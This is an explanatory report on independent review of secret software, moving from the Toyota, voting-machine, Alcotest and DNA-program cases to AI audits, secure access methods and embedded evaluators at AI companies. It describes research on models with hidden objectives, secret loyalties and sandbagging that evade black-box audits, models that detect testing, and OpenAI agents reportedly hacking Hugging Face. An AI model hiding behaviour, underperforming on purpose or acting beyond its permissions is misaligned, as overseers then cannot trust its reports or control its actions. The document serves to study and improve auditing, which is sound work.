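The same lawsuit shows how poorly a court's timetable can fit a code review. In May 2013, a month after the deadline for their main reports, the plaintiff's experts found what they called the full-throttle bug. They believed it could open the throttle completely even when the car was standing still. In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Selna excluded Barr's report on the bug as too late, though he admitted that reviewing millions of lines of code was not an enviable job. He later barred all testimony about the bug because the experts could have tested it but hadn't, whereas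 a safety regulator would have wanted someone to run the test.

None of the three reviews proved that software caused a particular crash. NASA noted that complaints rose after publicity and that drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, though it couldn't estimate how often. But Barr's evidence is strong that one fault can disable both the throttle control and most of its fail-safes, and a carmaker should fix such a design without waiting for proof that it has caused a death.

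Barr's review did little to change the cars already on the road, and NHTSA didn't order a recall over task death. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public, but the charge concerned floor mats and sticking pedals. Barr's slides and a redacted transcript of his testimony became public, but his 800-page report stayed confidential.

### Voting machines that had passed their tests

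From the 1990s, private laboratories tested American voting machines against voluntary federal standards. The vendors chose and paid the laboratories. The laboratories kept their reports confidential, so even the election officials who relied on the results often couldn't read the reports.

In 2003, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities were able to read voting machine code without permission because Diebold, a leading vendor, had left it on a public website. They found that Diebold's machines encrypted votes with a key written into the program, so anyone who learned the key from one machine could use it on the others. Douglas Jones, a computer scientist who examined voting machines for Iowa, had warned the system's earlier developer about the same weakness in 1997. The machines had nevertheless passed their laboratory tests.

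Ciber, a Colorado company, tested much of the voting software used in the United States. In 2006 the US Election Assistance Commission, which was taking over supervision of the testing laboratories, declined to accredit Ciber after assessors found that it wasn't following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it had carried out all the required tests. The commission didn't announce this, and the public learned of it only from press reports in January 2007, after the midterm elections. Ciber may have carried out all the tests, but nobody could rely on them without the records.

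In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned a review of voting systems the state had already approved. The University of California recruited computer scientists, some of whom read the source code while others tried to break into the machines. They had about two months to examine products from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia.

The reviewers found serious flaws in all three systems. In the Diebold system, for example, someone with brief access to a single machine could plant malicious software that might spread through a county's election computers and change votes. The reviewers published detailed reports but put the instructions an attacker would need in confidential appendices, so voters and other experts could judge the findings while the code stayed secret.

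Vendors and county officials objected that the reviewers had source code, manuals and plenty of time with the machines, and had ignored the seals and procedures that protect the machines in a real election. The objection is fair about the likelihood of an attack, and the reviewers found no evidence that anyone had changed an election result. But a dishonest employee could also have had the code and the time, and security is fragile if it depends on poll workers noticing a broken seal.

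The laboratories failed for at least two reasons. The vendors paid them, so they had little reason to be strict. The standards also focused on whether the machines worked and whether the code followed style rules, so a laboratory could have met every requirement without trying to break into a machine.

In August 2007, Bowen withdrew her approval of the systems and restored it with conditions. Counties could keep only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen in each polling place, for voters with disabilities, and had to count its paper records by hand. A fourth vendor, ES&S, had missed the deadline for handing over one of its systems, so Bowen withdrew approval of that system too.

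Federal supervision of the laboratories is now tighter, and the commission publishes their test reports. Vendors still choose and pay them.

### The Alcotest in New Jersey

New Jersey police measured drivers' blood alcohol with the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by the German company Draeger. In *State v. Chun*, 20 people accused of drunk driving challenged the machine and asked to see its source code. A retired judge appointed by the state's Supreme Court found it reliable after months of hearings in which the defence had no access to the code. The Supreme Court then had the code reviewed before ruling.

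The two sides couldn't agree on an independent reviewer, so each chose its own. Draeger chose SysTest Labs, a company that also tested voting machines, and the defendants chose Base One Technologies. Each reviewer reached conclusions that helped its client, as the experts did in the experiments on bias. SysTest thought the code did its job, while Base One thought it was too badly written to trust.

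One of Base One's complaints was about how the program averaged a series of readings. It averaged the first two, averaged that result with the third, and so on. For readings of 8, 8, 8 and 12, this method gives 10 instead of the ordinary average of 9, because the last reading makes up half of the result. This looks like a mistake, but whether it matters depends on how much the readings vary within one breath.

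In March 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the Alcotest was generally reliable. However, the reviewers had found a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered the state to correct the software and, until then, to recalculate the results in such cases. It treated most of Base One's other criticisms as matters of style. The prosecutions went ahead, and the review helped a small group of drivers.

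The state never installed the corrected software. It told the court in 2013 that it planned to replace the machines instead, and the court didn't force it to make the changes.

In 2018 the court threw out results from the same machines, in a ruling that could affect more than 20,000 people. It did so because a police sergeant responsible for calibrating the machines had skipped a required temperature check, which a source code review couldn't have found.

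### New York City's DNA program

Public bodies sometimes keep their software secret too. New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to interpret samples containing several people's DNA, and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. The program calculated how much more likely the evidence was if the suspect had contributed DNA to the sample than if an unknown person had. The laboratory refused to give defence lawyers the code.

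In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show the source code of its DNA program to Nathaniel Adams, an expert for Kevin Johnson, who was facing a gun charge. Adams found that the program sometimes discarded data from parts of the DNA without telling the user. The program multiplies the results from different places in the DNA. In a simplified example, if three places give 10, 4 and 0.5, the evidence is 20 times more likely if the suspect contributed. If the program drops the third, which points towards innocence, the figure becomes 40. Dropping a different one could help the suspect instead.

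The medical examiner's office defended the step as a sensible precaution, and it may have been. But the laboratory had changed the program after a state commission approved it, and people relying on the results couldn't have known about the change. The judge never ruled on whether the program was reliable, because Johnson pleaded guilty.

A protective order also prevented Adams from discussing the details with lawyers in other cases. Caproni lifted it in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then published the code. The laboratory had already switched to a different program for new cases.

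Defence lawyers could also challenge FST without reading its code, although only the code review revealed the discarded data. In 2015 a Brooklyn judge excluded FST results because scientists had not generally accepted the method, and in 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting them.

### Who chose the reviewers and who could act

When the parties chose their own reviewers, as in the Toyota lawsuits and the Alcotest case, the reviewers' conclusions favoured the side that hired them. They disagreed more about how serious the code's problems were than about what the code contained. NASA and Barr both reported that the Camry's software had thousands of global variables, which any part of a program can change, but only Barr called the software defective. A judge can learn a lot from two hired experts' disagreement, especially if each can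 examine the other's evidence. But a reviewer chosen by neither side would be very useful when the dispute is about how serious a fault is.

Public bodies chose the reviewers for both the NASA and California reviews, but the results were quite different. California's teams found flaws in two months, partly because a security reviewer can prove a weakness by breaking into the machine, while NASA had to look for a rare accident that left no trace. How reassuring a clean result should be therefore depends much less on how many lines of code the reviewers read than on whether they could have seen the fault if it was there. This is one reason why safety-critical software should record its own failures.

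The reviewers' findings had the most effect when someone could act on them immediately. Bowen could withdraw approval from voting machines, and did so within days of the reports. The Oklahoma jury could only award money, and the New Jersey court ordered a correction but then let the state leave it out.

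## How much access a reviewer needs, and ways to give it without leaks

NASA and Barr saw different amounts of Toyota's code, but they also had different clients and deadlines, so comparing them can't show how much access matters. Experiments with AI models can isolate the effect of access. Researchers plant a fault in a model, give auditors different kinds of access to it, and record which auditors find the fault.

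### Auditing games with AI models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to investigate it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only send it queries did not. This was one small exercise, and the teams may have differed in skill. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

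Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time an evaluator gets. Black-box access sometimes includes the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each word. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while answering) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Time can be short at any level of access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

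Reading a model's training data can reveal harmful behaviour that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. Five ways of questioning the models found nothing, even when the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured but not the trigger, the best method succeeded 17% of the time. An AI monitor that read samples of the training conversations could pick out the harmful ones, though less precisely when they were rarer. A reviewer can use this method only if the company hands over the real training data.

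*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid abilities by doing worse on some tests than they could have. The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their activations, but classified only one correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled the three other models as sandbaggers.

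The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but training sometimes improved honest models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Only one team of auditors took part, so the game can't show how often such methods succeed.

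Deeper access doesn't always help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models that were trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and not to admit them. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses. Using ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second AI write varied passages for the model to continue as plain text. No tool for inspecting or altering activations did as well, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

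The agent sometimes ignored useful tools or couldn't tell important evidence from noise. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best current models, so a better agent might make better use of the same internal data. The winning tool also required feeding the model raw text, which chat products don't usually allow, so even black-box auditors may need special permission from the company.

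Internal evidence can also look more convincing than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared kinds of evidence across 60 audit cases and included a control in which the auditor received internal evidence from the wrong case. The paper doesn't claim that white-box access generally improves audits.

### Which audits need to look inside

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure when access matters by training small programs to act as auditors. They varied each program's size, how much of a model it saw and how many queries it could make.

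In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. More queries helped much more than seeing inside the model, which barely helped because the answer was already in the outputs.

In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors by how often they rated a substituted answer as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 50%. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers scored about 50% however many queries they made. Auditors with full access to the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, averaged about 69%.

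The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors scored 92% after learning from 100 examples with one layer's activations, and 90% after learning from 3,000 examples without activations. Further layers usually added almost nothing. This suggests that a company could sometimes give an auditor one layer's activations and keep the rest private. But auditors kept learning more from deeper layers of one of the four models, Mistral, so a rule based on one model may not suit another. Auditors with full access also scored only 67%, instead of 99%, on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on.

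Black-box tests can work very well on simple models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts using queries alone. Giving it the weights of two unflawed models barely improved its descriptions of them. But these models had only 25 inputs each, so an auditor could explore them far more thoroughly than it could explore a chatbot, which accepts almost any text. Of the problems GPT-6 Astra reported that a program could check, 15% were not in the model.

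In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise the reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions shape which ones they choose. They may also misjudge what caused an output if they don't know how the company designed the model. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to see the model's internals and information about its development.

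There is a strong argument that auditors can miss faults when they test only a limited number of inputs. If a fault appears in one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has only a 1% chance of seeing it. The secret-loyalty experiment shows how a fault can escape even a deliberate search. The later experiments are weaker evidence that auditors will find such faults if they can see a model's internals. For now, training records and permission to fine-tune may often help an auditor more than a copy of the weights.

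### Six ways to show a reviewer a secret

A manufacturer can choose from several methods that reveal different things and require trust in different people.

| Method | What the reviewer learns | What stays hidden | Whom one must still trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded reading room | Whatever the company puts in the room | Details that the company doesn't let out | The company, to supply everything relevant | Routine in lawsuits |
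| Small cleared team | Whatever the members have clearance to see | Details, from the rest of the audit firm and the public | The team's honesty and skill | Routine in company mergers |
| Code in escrow | Nothing until release, then the deposited code | The code, until release | The escrow agent, and the company to deposit the right version | Established for business software |
| Secure computing environment | The results both sides agreed to release | The model from the reviewer, and the tests from the company | The chip maker and the approved software | Trials on small AI systems |
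| Tests run by the company | The results the company reports | Everything inside the product | The company | Routine |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave a particular result | The model's weights | The mathematics and the proof software | Research on AI models, too costly for large ones |

### Letting people read the secrets

In a guarded reading room, the company puts code or records on computers with no internet connection and checks what reviewers take out. Toyota's opponents read its source code this way. The room protects secrets well, but the company chooses which material reviewers can see and often decides what they can take out.

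OpenAI used a similar arrangement after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out gaps.

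OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. The investigators state at the start of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This safeguard is easy to add and useful, because it gives readers the investigators' judgement of redactions that readers can't inspect themselves. Access was still incomplete because the investigators couldn't query the main model involved in the attack, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

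A small cleared team limits the number of people who know a secret. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members read confidential data but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could let three vetted engineers read a car's braking code and share only their conclusions with colleagues. Brundage and colleagues also mention splitting an audit among auditors who each examine a different part. That reduces the damage from a leak but makes it easier to miss a fault in how the parts interact. At the FAA, for example, separate groups received only fragments of information about MCAS.

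Escrow means leaving a copy of the code with a neutral agent, who releases it only under agreed conditions. Businesses use it so they can maintain important software if the supplier goes bankrupt. A contract could also require the agent to release the code to investigators after a serious accident. Escrow doesn't include a review of the code, but it prevents a manufacturer from quietly changing the code before investigators arrive.

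The manufacturer might deposit a different version of the code from the one in its products. To check this, the agent can build the program from the deposited code and compare its hash with that of the software in a car bought from a dealer. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The comparison works only if building the same code always produces an identical file, which manufacturers have to arrange in advance.

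### Running tests without revealing the product

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner. To use one for an audit, the company and the evaluator first agree on a test program. The chip then produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, which both sides check. The company sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in encrypted test questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

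This also protects the evaluator, because the company can't train its model to answer questions it can't see. But both sides have to read the test program carefully, because a mistake in it could release the weights along with the score. The chip may also have flaws that let an attacker read its memory.

Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a setup with Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time. Enclaves are also better suited to tests that evaluators can specify in advance than to open-ended investigations, in which evaluators use each result to decide what to test next.

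A much simpler method is for the reviewer to write the tests and the company to run them. An outside expert could tell a carmaker to simulate 1,000 encounters with stationary lorries and report every result. The carmaker wouldn't have to reveal any code, but it could test a special version of its software or leave out bad results. The dishonest developer in Goyal and colleagues' second task cheated in much the same way.

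Spot checks make such cheating riskier. If the carmaker falsifies 20 of the 1,000 results, and the reviewer picks 100 tests at random to repeat in the carmaker's laboratory, the reviewer has an 88% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests. This works only if the carmaker can't predict which tests the reviewer will choose and the repeated tests use the same version of the software as the originals. For AI models, whose answers can vary from run to run, the reviewer would also have to control the settings that cause the variation.

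Cryptography could remove the need to trust the company's report. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The reviewer sends a test question, and the company returns the model's answer with a proof that the sealed model produced it. The reviewer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check would fail if the company had used another model.

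The proof doesn't show that the test was good or that customers use the same model. A company could seal a safe model for the auditor and sell an unsafe one. To rule this out, the company would also have to prove that the sealed model produced the answers customers receive. Charnock and colleagues expect that these tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, a reviewer of a large AI model will usually learn more by working in a guarded room and spot-checking the company's tests.

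### Whether deeper access is a security risk

AI companies have a serious objection to sharing more, which is that a model's weights could be stolen from the evaluator. A rival or foreign government that stole them could use the model without paying for its development, and could remove its safeguards. An evaluator with fewer than 50 employees may be easier to break into than the company that built the model.

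Hurel and colleagues' report, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates how much different kinds of access contribute to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. Permission to change a model's internals received the highest risk rating, while queries and test results were among the lowest. The ratings, which the report calls indicative, are based on expert judgement rather than counts of actual leaks.

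Every level of access carries some risk. Someone with only black-box access can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy, and the probabilities the model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Employees can also be a risk. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Refusing outside audits therefore wouldn't remove the risk, though each additional person with access adds to it.

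The report's most relevant example of a leak is Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent soon after Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The leak is good evidence against handing out copies of weights, but much weaker evidence against letting an auditor study them on the company's own computers.

Fine-tuning is harder to make safe. It was useful in the sandbagging game, but it requires the kind of access the RUSI experts considered most dangerous. A company can reduce the risk by letting the auditor train a separate copy on the company's computers and deleting it afterwards. The auditor then can't tamper with the model customers use. A malicious auditor could still remove the copy's safeguards and ask it for help with a cyberattack, so the company needs to vet auditors, make their accounts expire automatically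 and restrict the copy's internet access.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend recording auditors' sessions. This conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' proposal to prevent companies from watching auditors' tests, since a company that sees the questions can prepare for them next time. As a compromise, a third party could keep the recordings and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

Security specialists generally advise giving people only the access they need for a task. This is a good starting point for audits, provided that auditors can ask for more when they find something unexpected. The investigators at OpenAI discovered what was missing from their data only after they began to analyse it.

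## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The secure methods described above are useful only if AI companies let outsiders in to use them. Few did until September 2026, when the heads of several companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. By December, Anthropic had arranged this with METR, a non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses use Anthropic's models. OpenAI had agreed to narrower pilots with four organisations.

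### Outside testing before the evaluators moved in

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing as it stood at the end of 2025. Companies and evaluators almost always negotiated a confidential contract for each job, so regulators and the public rarely saw the terms. Companies' reports on new models sometimes mentioned outside testers without describing the testers' methods, and Google DeepMind's reports often didn't name the testers they mentioned. Readers therefore couldn't ask those unnamed testers what they had found or whether they were free to discuss it.

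Even METR and Apollo Research, which had better access than most, got little beyond the ability to query models. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the extras in such pilots were some internal documents, the models' written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview. Companies often wouldn't promise to keep the evaluators' test questions out of later training, which could let the next model learn the answers. When their computers were overloaded, some providers also switched to a weaker version of a model without telling the evaluators, who could then be testing the wrong model.

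Evaluators were funded by philanthropy and by payments from AI companies, which took part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. They did not recommend a particular way of paying evaluators because there was so little evidence on the alternatives, but they thought payment by insurers or regulators deserved the most attention.

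The survey's authors included staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, and they relied on their own experience where nobody had published anything. They are well placed to describe these contracts, but many of them also want more access, so they have a reason to stress how little they had.

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four AI companies, including OpenAI. METR acknowledged in the report that its working relationships with the companies had affected some of its choices. Brundage and colleagues had worried about this dependence on future access. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers still can't tell what it would have written if it had no relationships with the companies to protect.

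### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and in that time a badly behaved model could do harm, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it uses the model. A tester who only queries the finished model can't see those procedures. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

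Apollo Research's best example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. The problem arose much earlier in development than the point at which outsiders normally start testing, so a better test of the finished model couldn't have prevented it. Similarly, an inspector who sees only finished aircraft would have trouble learning about a failed simulator test from years before. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

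In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow development, with embedded evaluators as an early step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators similar access, and the heads of other companies supported the idea. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

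The arrangements that followed differ in most of the ways that matter for independence.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | No fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Comparable to an employee's, as Anthropic describes it | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
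| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | No agreed standard for reporting yet | Yes, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment | No agreed standard yet | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information |
| Other ties | One evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic | Accenture uses Claude and sells services based on it | Apollo Research has done joint research with OpenAI, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire |

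### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports and kept only a right to require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

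METR had already started work in August. It wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a company whose models help build better ones could improve them faster than anyone can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. A year earlier, Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had held more than one interview.

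METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was a combined index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

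The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the disclosure that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

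Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than most. If AI progress is dangerously fast, a detailed account of how one company sped up could make the problem worse. But the same details are very valuable to Anthropic's rivals, so keeping them secret also protects its profits. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

The redactions matter more here because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The public can reasonably accept an auditor's reading of a gauge without seeing the gauge, but when an auditor weighs conflicting evidence, other experts might weigh it differently, and they need to see it to do so. In the six-day investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators could state that nothing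 important to their conclusions was missing apart from the redactions they noted. A second evaluator who read the full evidence in confidence and wrote a separate opinion would help readers without revealing Anthropic's methods.

Access was also valuable because it let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative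 than "less than two".

Anthropic used a factor of two as its warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed. Without METR, few outsiders would have known that it was a close question whether the threshold had been crossed, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

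An earlier review also suggests that METR will criticise a company it depends on. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had since appeared, including its own tests.

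METR expected Anthropic to correct the report in response. It published both its original review and an updated one, so that readers could see what had been wrong before the corrections. This is a good solution to the problem of auditors softening drafts in private. METR also said that, for a previous review, Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

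In both reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed that the risk was low, and that conclusion may have been right. A harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to keep using it.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Accenture would attack Anthropic's models to look for weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, will lead it.

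When Accenture announced in January that it would buy Faculty, the company had more than 400 AI specialists and was already working on safety with both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had at most 50 staff. Small non-profits may not be able to supply enough evaluators to embed some in every leading AI company all year round.

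But Accenture has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group, that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude, and that Accenture would become a leading partner for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. On its website, Accenture offers clients a team of Claude experts and a cybersecurity product launched with Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

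Accenture's position differs from Arthur Andersen's at Enron because much of its income from Claude comes from businesses other than Anthropic that want help using the model. These clients may give Accenture a reason to be strict, since a dangerous model could harm them and damage Accenture's reputation. But if Accenture reports a serious fault in Claude, some clients may postpone their projects, and Accenture will lose that work even if Anthropic accepts the criticism.

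The earlier calculation needs another term to cover this. Let D be the profit that Accenture would lose on its other Claude work after an honest but damaging report. A false pass then pays when

qV + D > pL.

Changing who pays the evaluator doesn't remove this conflict. Suppose a public body assigned the evaluators and paid them from a common fund, so that q, the chance of losing the evaluation work by being honest, was close to zero. With invented figures of $5 million for D and $20 million for L, the cost of exposure, honesty would still pay only if the chance of exposure was above 25%. Exposure would probably also cost Accenture some of its Claude business, which would raise L.

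Anthropic doesn't defend the client-pays model. It said in the same announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic would prefer money from a common pool or from governments, but is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. That is a fair reason to start with direct payment, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose an evaluator with so much other business at stake, although scale is probably part of the reason.

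Other large firms might have had similar conflicts. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) describes an alliance with PwC, and Fortune (2026) reported one with KPMG, which is building Claude into the system it uses to serve clients. Both are among the four biggest accounting firms. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on either company, but also gives it an interest in how customers feel about AI in general.

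Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the people who sell Claude and not rewarding the evaluators for those sales. Outsiders would need to know the rules and who enforces them. Accenture planned to make Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its chief technology officer when it bought the company, so the two sides of the business may be hard to separate at the top.

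### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for outside evaluators. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and records of earlier tests. The staff's task is to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

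Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a large gap in the publication rules. One of the main arguments for embedding evaluators was that such models can be dangerous before the public knows about them. Transluce can report serious problems in these models to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings. That committee is a better audience than the engineers who built the model, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

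Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer visit, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on training meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals (scheming). That experience will help it understand the systems, but Apollo may also have to assess methods it helped to study, though testing a method is less compromising than designing it.

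Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

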